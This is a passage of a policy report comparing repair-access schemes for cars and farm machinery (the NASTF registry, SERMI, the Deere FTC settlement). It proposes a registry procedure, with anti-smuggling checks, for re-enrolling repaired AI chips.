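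The registry controls access only through the carmakers. Thieves can also program keys with tools from other companies, and Autobody News describes this as the most common way to steal a car. Thieves have broken into repair shops and locksmiths' vans, and ambushed locksmiths, to get these tools. NASTF's next step is to require a registry credential before anyone can add a key with such a tool, which would make a stolen tool much less useful. These robberies don't show how often members misuse their own access, and neither do the national totals of more than a million car thefts in both 2022 and 2023, which include thefts by many other methods.

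People who repair their own cars usually can't join, because they have no business license or liability policy. TechSpot's *Tech-packed cars are driving up repair bills and insurance costs* (2026) describes a Ford Ranger Raptor owner who replaced a faulty anti-lock brake module and bought Ford's diagnostic software and a new adapter. The software required professional security credentials to reset the anti-theft system. With the new module fitted, the truck either wouldn't start or cut out when shifted into drive. The owner could presumably have proved ownership as easily as a locksmith's customer, but the software had no option for this.

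### SERMI in Europe

European garages used to need a separate certificate from each carmaker to work on security systems. Digidentity's *SERMI Information for Independent Operators (IOs)* says these were slow and costly to obtain because every manufacturer had its own requirements. SERMI, short for security-related repair and maintenance information, replaces them with a single certificate that covers keys, door locks, the ignition and the engine's control unit. The scheme is based on a 2021 EU regulation, so carmakers have to accept approved repairers instead of choosing which ones to trust.

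Approval works as follows:

1. A national accreditation body, such as Spain's ENAC, accredits inspection companies.
2. An inspection company checks that a garage manages security properly, files repair orders, and verifies both the vehicle's identification number and the customer. DEKRA's *Security Related Vehicle Repair and Maintenance Information (SERMI)* lists these requirements.
3. The inspection company invites the garage's employees to apply for personal digital certificates, using tools from Digidentity, the scheme's official trust center. It can later change an employee's authorization, according to Digidentity's *SERMI Information for Conformity Assessment Bodies*.
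4. The employee uses the certificate to get security information from any participating carmaker.

The inspector is neither a carmaker nor a competitor of the garage. Carmakers and independent businesses jointly manage the SERMI association, so neither can write the rules alone. If one employee abuses the system, the inspector can withdraw that person's authorization without shutting out the whole garage.

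This arrangement was slow to set up. According to ENAC's *The SERMI scheme for accessing vehicle security against theft information*, Europe's accreditation bodies spent several months revising the scheme to fit the 2021 regulation, and inspection companies could seek accreditation only after those bodies had approved it. Joining probably takes more work than in the United States, because SERMI examines the business as well as the person.

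The UK has adopted the scheme too, although reports differ on whether it has launched. MOTester's *SERMI scheme goes live in UK* describes it as fully operational, while Garage Talk's *With SERMI expected to launch in 2026, is the UK Aftermarket ready?* describes it as upcoming. Both say that garages without approval will lose work. SERMI now counts replacing an engine control unit as a security job, so even garages that never make keys may need a certificate.

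### Time lost to manufacturers' software

After a car repair shop passes vetting, it still has to buy and run each carmaker's software. For *Closing Shop*, Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) surveyed independent repair shops across the United States about this, compared software prices and read the contracts that mechanics have to accept. All three work for groups that campaign for repair laws: iFixit, U.S. PIRG's education fund and FULU.

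The mechanics said that about one repair in five needed the manufacturer's software. Their median estimate was that each such repair took an extra 1.25 hours for buying access, downloading, logging in and waiting. Wiens and colleagues extrapolated this to 83 million hours a year, or the working time of 42,000 technicians. At a typical shop rate of $140 an hour, that comes to about $12 billion.

The total is much less certain than the complaint behind it. It relies on the mechanics' own estimates and counts waiting time at the full shop rate, even though a mechanic can often work on another car during a download. Dealers presumably spend some time on logins and updates too, so only part of the 1.25 hours is an extra burden on independents. But multiplying a median by the number of repairs would understate the total if a minority of repairs take far longer than the rest.

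In the same survey, 88 percent of the mechanics said they had refused work during the previous year because the software they needed was unavailable to them or too expensive. The figure includes anyone who refused even one job, so it doesn't measure how much work was refused.

The way PIRG recruited mechanics may have raised both figures. In *Right to Repair Survey*, posted in March 2026, Massachusetts shop owner Ferraina (2026) told other mechanics about a visitor with a repair survey. Anyone could also take the survey on PIRG's website. If this was the survey behind *Closing Shop*, mechanics with strong feelings about software were probably more likely to respond. Ferraina had few complaints himself, but said he hardly worked on German cars anymore because reprogramming them took so long.

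### The case against John Deere

Deere's farm machines have many control units, and a new unit may need programming before the machine will work properly. In January 2025 the FTC and a group of states sued Deere for monopolizing the repairs that depend on this software. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Deere gave its dealers a full repair program called Service ADVISOR and offered farmers a version that lacked many key functions, so dealers carried out all the repairs that required the full program.

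The complaint quotes Deere's internal messages. One executive said that when a machine came into the shop, "we can control the parts going on the machine". An employee predicted that the farmers' version would cost too much for nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". The FTC also accused Deere of raising unfounded environmental and safety concerns to defeat state repair laws.

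Deere called the case baseless. It argued that it couldn't monopolize repair services because it doesn't provide them directly, according to *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026). Independent businesses do own most dealerships, but the FTC alleged that Deere profited from the parts its dealers fitted, which weakens the argument. *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (Farm Policy News, 2026) reports that a judge refused in June 2025 to end the case early. The parties then settled before trial, and Deere neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

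### The settlements

The FTC filed the settlement on July 8, 2026. Its terms are in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). The order gains legal force when the judge signs it, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. For ten years, Deere must offer owners and independent repairers the same repair functions as its dealers:

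- **Security functions.** These include replacing and programming control units and resetting any immobilizer or electronic lock that stands in the way of a repair.
- **Price.** Deere must charge fair and reasonable prices, taking into account what owners and independent repairers can afford.
- **New tools.** Deere must share these once more than half of its U.S. dealer locations have them. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, explained that a tool this widespread is no longer experimental.
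- **Consent.** Deere may verify a user's login and require an independent repairer to have the owner's consent, but it can't make that consent unreasonably hard to get.
- **Offline use.** By December 31, 2026, people must be able to diagnose and reprogram machines without a connection.

One exception covers engines that an unnamed company supplies for a few models. Deere must seek that company's approval before releasing some functions for those engines, and the order sets no deadline for the supplier to agree.

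404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* welcomed the deal as the first without half measures. A separate private settlement, announced in April, would pay $99 million to farmers who bought repairs from Deere's dealers. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that it has only preliminary approval, with a final hearing on January 19, 2027. More than 200,000 people are eligible, so if all of them claimed, payments would average less than $500 before legal fees. One farmer, a former lead plaintiff, has objected that the compensation is too low. Deere and the other plaintiffs have agreed that the private settlement covers the same repair tools as the FTC's.

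### Deere's current tool

Deere launched Operations Center PRO Service in 2025, before it settled. The service lets farmers and independent repairers read fault codes and reprogram control units over a mobile connection or a cable. Deere set the price at $195 per machine per year (John Deere, 2025). RDO Equipment, a Deere dealer, also lists a fleet license for $4,995 in *Operations Center PRO Service*, which is cheaper for anyone with at least 26 machines.

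The tool had large gaps at first. John Deere's *Access all the tools you need* lists machines with parts the tool couldn't reprogram, including many planters and seeders and some recent tractors with replacement hydraulic valves. The tool also couldn't temporarily override the emissions system, which can cut a machine's power after a fault. Deere had added this override by August 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *New John Deere Tools Give Farmers More Repair Control*, so a farmer can now keep working during a repair.

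A year after the launch, the tool had about a thousand daily users, according to a Wired article quoted in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026). Deere has at least 1.8 million farm machines in the United States, but people need a repair tool only when something breaks or needs maintenance, so the number who use it over a whole season would be much higher. Wired's reporter also found that Deere struggled to make customers aware of the tool. To address this, the FTC order requires Deere to notify owners and directs dealers to promote it.

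### Design choices that widen or narrow access

| | U.S. car registry | SERMI | Deere under the FTC order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get access | Vetted professionals | Employees of approved businesses | Any owner or independent repairer |
| Who approves them | NASTF | Accredited inspection companies | Deere, with FTC and state oversight |
| What they need for each job | Customer's license and proof of ownership | Vehicle and customer checks, repair order | A valid login, and the owner's consent if Deere asks for it |
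| Who may be left out | Owners | Owners and unapproved garages | Owners of machines with some outside suppliers' engines |

Outside approval makes it hard for a carmaker to reject a repairer simply to protect its dealers. It also saves time, since one credential works for many brands. Deere still controls the accounts for its own tool, so a farmer it wrongly refuses depends on the FTC or a state to step in. The order makes it easier for them to do so by requiring Deere to report complaints, but only for ten years.

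Carmakers have narrowed access by asking for security credentials too often. Secure gateways make it harder to tamper with a car's computers, but they can also block mechanics from routine work. Wiens and colleagues want lawmakers to stop carmakers from requiring gateways for regular repairs. A carmaker could let mechanics do routine work without credentials and ask for them only when someone tries to reset the immobilizer or add a key, which would help a thief.

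Deere's order shows that a manufacturer can give owners security functions without making them register as professionals. This is riskier for cars, because a thief might use forged papers to pose as the owner. A carmaker could reduce the risk by checking the owner's identity in person or against official registration records. That would take longer than a locksmith's visit, but it would have given the Ranger owner a way to finish the repair.

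Offline use matters most on farms, where a machine may break down during harvest in a field with no signal. Apple's Repair Assistant doesn't work offline, and neither does any system that fetches a new code from the manufacturer for each job. However, offline use also means a manufacturer can't immediately block a stolen login on a laptop that never connects. The manufacturer could limit the damage by making each offline permission expire after a few days, which would still give a farmer time to finish most repairs.

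## A re-enrollment procedure for repaired AI chips

An AI chip such as NVIDIA's H100 can prove its identity after most repairs without its manufacturer's approval. A registry would still need a way to correct the rest of the chip's record, which published proposals barely cover. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early plan for verifying rules on AI training, calls for a directory of chip owners that stays accurate when chips break or change hands. It doesn't explain who would update the directory or what proof they would need. The June text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported chips, but it includes no procedure for repairs.

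A regulator could fill this gap by combining existing attestation with parts of the registry proposals and some new rules. The label *exists* marks what chip owners can do today, *proposed* marks what published work has suggested, and *inferred* marks what seems to follow from how the technology works but has not been tried.

### The parties and the record

A repair involves up to five parties, although one organization may play several of these roles:

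- The **holder** owns the chip, or runs it for the owner, and is responsible for where it is.
- The **repairer** does the work, and may be the holder's own technician, an independent business or the manufacturer.
- The **manufacturer** certifies the chip's key at the factory and publishes revocations.
- The **registry** keeps the record and signs each binding.
- The **regulator** makes the rules and investigates smuggling.

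The binding should link a chip's key to a holder and a building, but not to the server or the board, because repairs can break those extra links.

| Field in the record | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's permanent public key | Identifies the chip | Exists in the manufacturer's certificate |
| Module serial number | Helps people find the module | Exists on labels |
| Holder, building and past transfers | Shows who is responsible for the chip | Proposed |
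| Condition: active, spare, in repair, missing or retired | Explains why a chip is silent | Inferred |
| Fault, repairer, dates and what happened to the old part | Lets an inspector follow up | Exists for some other exports |
| Latest signed reply and location check | Shows how fresh the evidence is | Inferred |

The proposed fields come mainly from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which would identify chips by serial number. This is risky because labels can be moved to other hardware. In a recent criminal case, U.S. prosecutors allege that people smuggling Supermicro servers to China kept dummy servers for inspectors to look at. According to Fortune (2026), cameras filmed two of them peeling off serial-number labels with a hair dryer and sticking them on the dummies, which later also fooled Commerce Department auditors. A relabeled dummy couldn't sign a message with the missing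 chip's key.

The repair fields have a precedent in RPL, the export exception for replacement parts. According to eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, exporters who use it for explosives detectors and certain military items must record the type of repair, the item's location, who received it, and a certification that the old part was destroyed or returned. A chip registry could collect much the same information. Possible formats include an onboarding voucher, a signed document that passes a device from one owner to the next, and a platform certificate, a signed list of a machine's components.

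### From a broken chip to a closed case

1. **Open a case.** The holder tells the registry which chip has failed and who will repair it. Most large operators already run monitoring software that could send this report automatically. (*Inferred*)
2. **Suspend the old binding.** The registry marks the chip "in repair", so that its silence doesn't set off an alarm, and starts a clock of perhaps 30 days. This changes only the record. If the chip still runs, it keeps running. (*Inferred*, though the June text would require Commerce to allow "reasonable time" for repairs to a tracking mechanism)
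3. **Prove possession of the key.** After the repair, the registry sends the chip a new random number and checks the signed reply. New firmware can change the key that an H100 signs with, so the registry has to follow the certificates back to the permanent key. (*Exists*)
4. **Check for theft, diversion and duplicates.** The registry looks for the key among revoked, stolen, diverted and retired chips, and checks whether it is active somewhere else. (Revocation lists *exist*. The others are *inferred*)
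5. **Sign the new binding.** The new binding contains the number of the one it replaces, and the registry cancels the old one at the same moment, so a chip can never have two. The new binding is provisional at first. (*Inferred*)
6. **Confirm the location.** Trusted servers time the chip's replies. If the result fits the building on record, the binding becomes final. If it doesn't, the registry asks for another test and then for an inspection. (*Proposed*, and NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool already verifies locations)
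7. **Close the case.** The holder reports what happened to any part that didn't go back into service. The registry retires a dead chip only after it receives proof that somebody destroyed it. (*Proposed*)

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends this kind of layering for location checks. On-site visits are more reliable than video inspections because a dishonest holder could stage a video or generate one with AI.

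For a routine repair, software could carry out steps 3 to 6 within minutes. The repairer never handles anything secret, because the chip produces its own signature. In the car registries, by contrast, somebody has to vet locksmiths first, because they receive codes that a thief could also use. A chip registry can therefore accept ordinary repairs from anyone and check the chip instead of the repairer.

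### Exchanging a module

Suppose a cloud company in Dublin keeps 20 H100 modules in its data center, all enrolled as spares. When a module fails, the company's monitoring software opens a case and the registry suspends the failed chip's binding. An independent technician plugs in a spare. It signs the registry's challenge and passes the checks, and its status changes from "spare" to "active". Nobody has to contact NVIDIA, though the registry uses NVIDIA's certificates and revocation data.

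The technician sends the failed module to a workshop, which confirms to the registry that it has arrived. If the workshop only needs to replace a burned-out power component, the module returns to Dublin as a spare with the same key, and the registry closes the case. If the chip has failed, the workshop has it destroyed and keeps the rest of the module for parts. Only the chip carries the key, so the registry would learn nothing more from the destruction of the whole module.

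Export rules could hinder this repair. If the company orders a replacement from the United States under the RPL exception, it has to give up the old module and so can't have it repaired as a spare. The exception lets a company refill, one part at a time, a stock of spares that the government approved with the original equipment. AI chips may not qualify for the exception at all, because a separate section of the regulations, also on eCFR, restricts such exceptions for particular items. If they do qualify, Commerce could amend the exception to accept a registry entry showing that the old module is back in service at the same site, as long as the total number of modules still matches the number the government approved.

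### Reusing a chip from a scrapped server

A bank in Frankfurt scraps a server with a broken baseboard and sells it to a recycler. The recycler finds that seven of the eight modules still work and sells one to a repairer in São Paulo, who fits it in a university's server.

At each sale, the old and new holders both sign the transfer. The buyer can have the chip sign a challenge before paying and can check the registry for reports of theft or diversion. This would improve on the present market, in which a buyer of used server processors can't see whether one is locked to another brand. Moving the chip to a different module's board wouldn't change the record, because the record is tied to the chip's key.

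The procedure is weakest while the module is in transit. Avellar notes that location checks based on delay reveal little during shipping or storage, since a chip without power can't reply. The registry could set a date by which the module must sign on in São Paulo. If it never does, the last holder who signed for it would have to explain why. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes the same principle for all diverted chips, because it gives every company in the chain a reason to be careful about the next one.

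The bank might also forget to release the modules, as many people forget to turn off Activation Lock before they sell a phone. That mistake shouldn't make seven working modules unusable. The registry could write to the bank, wait 14 days, and accept the recycler's proof of purchase if the bank doesn't object and nobody has reported a theft. A thief could occasionally exploit this rule, but only by forging the paperwork for a chip whose owner had noticed neither its disappearance nor the registry's letter.

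### Replacing a destroyed key

If an electrical fault damages the fuses that hold a chip's private key, the chip may fail to start, in which case it is scrap. If it still computes, it can no longer prove which chip it is, and a repairer can't write a new key because the fuses can be written only once.

The holder could keep using the chip under physical inspection. The June text would allow this in principle, since it accepts periodic audits instead of pings. Inspection makes sense for a large data center that auditors already visit, but for a single chip in a small company's server, the visits might cost more than the chip is worth. Another possibility is to attach a small security chip with its own certified key to the module, with a seal that shows whether anyone has removed it. That identity would be weaker because it would belong to the security chip, which a determined owner might move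 to another module.

In both cases, an inspector should examine the chip and compare it with the manufacturer's production records before the registry gives it a new identity. Otherwise a smuggler could present any diverted chip as one with a damaged key. The registry should also permanently revoke the old key and issue only one new identity for each old one it closes. Manufacturers could make the problem much rarer in future chips by burning a second certified key into a separate part of the silicon as a backup.

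### False scrapping

The simplest way to cheat would be to report a working chip as dead and ship it abroad. Ordinary breakdowns are common enough to hide this. At the upper estimate of 25 replacements a day, a fleet of 100,000 chips has about 9,000 reported failures a year. If 5 percent of those chips are unaccounted for, that is about 450 missing chips, enough to fill 56 servers. At the same rates, a registry of 10 million chips would have 45,000 unaccounted for each year, or about a fifth of the number that smugglers may have taken into China each year in 2024 and 2025.

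The main protection is to require the holder to hand in the dead chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of tamper-resistant chips for verifying treaties, suggests sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The facility would report directly to the registry, so the holder couldn't write its own receipt. The registry would also need to know that the destroyed chip was the right one. Since a dead chip can't sign, the facility could compare its markings with factory records, which is weaker evidence than a signature but much better than a label on a box.

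An inspector doesn't need to check all 9,000 cases. If 5 percent are false, the chance that a random sample of 90 contains at least one is

1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99 percent.

One missing chip proves little, because honest companies lose chips too. A sample of 200 would be more informative, since the inspector would expect about 10 missing chips at a loss rate of 5 percent but only 2 at 1 percent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends random samples at short notice, partly to prevent cover-ups. Here, a holder with a week's warning could borrow dead chips from someone else.

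Owners could similarly hide chips by reporting them as "in repair". The case record should name the workshop, so that an inspector who is told a chip is away for repair can check with the workshop the same day. The workshop's records should also account for every chip it receives as sent out, still there or retired. The study of tamper-resistant chips also proposes that such chips log when they are switched on and off. Three weeks of heavy use in the log would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the chip was in repair during that time.

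### Duplicate identities

Someone who steals a chip's private key can make another device impersonate the chip, and researchers have extracted such keys from some AMD server processors. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed hard-to-fake chip identities as an unsolved problem.

A copied key is easy to detect if both devices holding it reply to servers. A chip that replies to a server within two milliseconds must be within about 125 miles of it. If servers in Frankfurt and Singapore both get replies that fast, signed with the same key, the key must be in two devices. The registry should then suspend both bindings and send inspectors, because it can't tell from the signatures alone which device is the original.

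A careful smuggler would avoid this by running the real chip in secret and leaving a cheap substitute at the registered address to answer the pings. The substitute would have the right key and location but not the computing power. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests a test that could expose it, in which a data center must finish a calculation so large that only many machines in one place could do it in the time allowed. A registry might occasionally set such a test for a site that lists 800 chips. The test would interrupt paid work, and a smuggler who had removed only a few chips might still pass, so physical inspections remain necessary.

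### Laundering a diverted chip

A smuggled chip is worth more if its holder can make it look legitimate. A dealer might sell it through a repair workshop as a donor part, perhaps on a module with a failed chip's label. The label would not hide the chip's identity, because the registry would look up its key and find the chip listed as missing or destroyed. A retired chip that reappears should always trigger an investigation, starting with whoever certified its destruction.

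Chips sold before the registry began are harder to re-enroll because they have no earlier binding to check the dealer's story against. The study of tamper-resistant chips proposes an initial census based on manufacturers' records, and predicts good coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of these chips. After the census, anyone presenting an unregistered chip would have to show how it had passed from the manufacturer's first customer to them. Some honest owners of second-hand chips wouldn't have the paperwork, so the registry should accept late enrollments for a year or two and check them more closely.

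None of these checks would affect a chip that stays outside the system, such as the diverted chips that Shenzhen workshops repair for owners who don't want to enroll them. Re-enrollment can stop those chips from returning to the lawful market and stop lawful chips from leaving it unnoticed.

### Equal terms and a closed list of refusals

A technically sound procedure could still shut out independent repairers if the registry treated them worse than the manufacturer's own service. The Oregon act requires manufacturers to sell parts to independent repairers on terms equivalent to the best that authorized shops get, and without substantial restrictions that aren't reasonably necessary for the repair. This standard would transfer well to a registry, where it would mean the same software, fees and waiting times for everyone.

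The registry should also be able to refuse a chip only for reasons on a short, published list:

- The chip can't prove that it holds its key, and no inspector has confirmed its identity in another way.
- There is evidence that someone has extracted its key, or another device is using it.
- An earlier holder has reported the chip stolen or disputes the transfer.
- The regulator has found that somebody diverted the chip, or export law bars the new holder or location.

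A closed list of reasons for refusing re-enrollment would stop conditions from accumulating one by one, as Apple's checks did. The list would not include a missing contract with the manufacturer, a third-party power component or an expired warranty.

When the registry refuses a chip, it should give the holder a written reason and name someone outside the registry who can overturn the decision. This is harder in diversion cases because the evidence may come from an intelligence agency. The registry could at least tell the holder which listed reason applies, and a reviewer with a security clearance could examine the evidence.

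### Deadlines and provisional operation

While the registry decides, a provisional binding should let the holder use the chip normally but not sell it or move it to another country, because those steps would be the hardest to reverse. If the registry hasn't decided within ten working days, the binding should become final. The registry could still cancel it later if new evidence appeared, so a missed deadline wouldn't permanently protect a smuggler.

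At 9 to 25 replacements a day, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have 126 to 350 provisional replacements at any time if every case took the full two weeks. If software settled 95 percent of cases immediately, there would be 6 to 18, few enough for an inspector to look at individually.

### Offline sites and failed manufacturers

Some military and research data centers have no internet connection, so their chips can't answer a live challenge. The registry could instead send the site a batch of random numbers on a storage drive. A technician would have each repaired chip sign one, then send back the signatures. A valid signature would prove that the chip held its key at some point after the registry created the numbers. Inspectors would have to check the chip's location, because the registry can't estimate it from response time when the numbers travel on a drive.

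The registry also has to keep working if a manufacturer goes bankrupt or stops supporting an old model. When a chip first enrolls, the registry can check the manufacturer's certificates once and then issue its own certificate for the chip's permanent key. After that, it can recognize the chip without the manufacturer's servers. It should also keep copies of the last revocation list and the approved firmware fingerprints.

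Firmware is a harder problem because chips like the H100 run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A law could require the manufacturer to deposit its signing key with a third party, but anyone who stole the key could sign malicious firmware for every chip of that model. It is probably safer to leave old chips on the last official version and inspect them more often if somebody finds a serious flaw.

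### Who should approve a repaired chip

| | Manufacturer | Regulator | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge | Factory records and revocations | Export licenses and smuggling investigations | Whatever the others share |
| Main advantage | Could start soonest | Has the legal power to investigate | Has no repair business to protect |
| Main drawback | Competes with independent repairers | Has few staff, and foreign holders may distrust it | Doesn't exist yet |

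A manufacturer has good reasons to be too strict. NVIDIA can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reported that, after the Supermicro arrests, the company said it provides no service or support for diverted systems. That is the right policy for a chip that has been diverted, but legal caution and commercial interest would probably lead a manufacturer to refuse doubtful cases too.

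The regulator, by contrast, has no repair business, but it also has little capacity. Avellar describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, as struggling with a small budget and outdated technology. The $450 million that the administration requested for 2027 wouldn't fully solve these problems. Foreign governments may also dislike giving an American agency a continuously updated list of their chips.

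Avellar suggests that independent auditors accredited by the bureau could do some of the checking, although no such system exists yet. Europe's SERMI scheme for car security works in a similar way and shows that manufacturers can tolerate outside approval. The case for a neutral body is even stronger under an international agreement. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assigns supply-chain monitoring to a consortium of governments, on the grounds that no single country's inspectors could do it alone.

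It is probably best to divide the work. A neutral body would run the registry and approve routine cases, the regulator would decide only whether somebody had diverted a chip, and the manufacturer would supply certificates and revocations but have no vote on individual repairs. If the neutral body took too long to set up, Commerce could start with the manufacturer's software, as long as Commerce's own rules included the refusal list and the appeal.

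Money shouldn't be the main obstacle. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, the think tank that also published Avellar's work, estimates that software for delay-based checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Staff would cost more. A registry of 10 million chips might have 2,500 replacements a day. If 5 percent of those needed two hours of staff time, the registry would need about 50 full-time staff. At $150,000 a year each, they would cost less than a dollar per chip per year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a registry of owners and locations could be ready in under a year. Accrediting a neutral body would probably take longer, as it did for SERMI.

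### Oregon's three prohibitions

Oregon's act doesn't apply to chips never sold to consumers. Its three prohibitions are still a useful test for a re-enrollment procedure, especially since Colorado's version covers servers.

The procedure doesn't **prevent or inhibit a repair**, because a working chip starts as soon as somebody installs it. It would fail this test if the manufacturer's firmware kept the chip off until it received a signed binding, even if the registry always responded within minutes, because a working chip at a site with no connection would stay off.

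The registry should keep its own list of refused chips and not ask the manufacturer to revoke a chip's certificate unless someone has extracted the key. If NVIDIA revoked a certificate because the registry had refused the chip, the chip could no longer run confidential jobs, and its owner could fairly argue that the refusal had reduced its functionality.

**Misleading alerts** are easy to avoid. A management screen could accurately label a repaired chip "awaiting location check". Calling it an "unverified part" would be misleading if the chip had already passed its identity check, and might worry a customer for no reason.

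### The European duty of access

The procedure would easily meet the access duty in the EU's draft server rules if the registry published its enrollment software for anyone to use, including owners. The draft should also permit the step of opening a case, since it lets manufacturers require notification and the owner's authorization before anyone replaces such a part.

A duty of access does less to limit refusals. A registry could give every repairer the software on the first day and still reject the repaired chip. European repairers would then depend on the published list of reasons, or on the Repair Directive's test of "legitimate and objective factors", which doesn't cover equipment that businesses buy. A short clause in the server rules could require the software's result to depend only on the chip's identity and legal status.

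### Stolen and diverted chips that still work

Suppose a thief sells a working H100 to a repairer, who installs it for a customer in good faith, and the registry refuses to enroll it. If the chip keeps running, the customer can use it for years, and one who never plans to resell it or submit to an audit has little reason to care about the refusal. If the refusal stops the chip from running, the registry has blocked a functional part. Oregon's first prohibition forbids that and makes no exception for stolen parts.

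Some proposals would accept the block. The study of tamper-resistant chips discusses chips that need regular license renewals to keep working, and suggests that regulators could disable any chip that isn't where its owner registered it. Regulators could then disable diverted chips that no court can recover. But any mistake in the record could also cause a shutdown, and the record would change thousands of times a day.

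It makes more sense to let a stolen chip run and leave its recovery to the courts, which can order its return as with any other stolen property. The registry makes this easier because the chip's key proves which chip it is. Chips diverted to China are harder to deal with, because an American court order would have little effect there and refusing them a registry record would have even less.

A legislature that wanted those chips to stop working would need to write an explicit exception into any pairing ban that covers them, as Oregon did for overheated batteries. The exception should apply only after a court or regulator has made a finding about the particular chip, and the holder should have a chance to respond first. But the shutdown mechanism would have to be in every chip before anyone knew which ones smugglers would take. Lawful owners would therefore face the risk, which NVIDIA has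 warned about, that hackers would find a way to use it.
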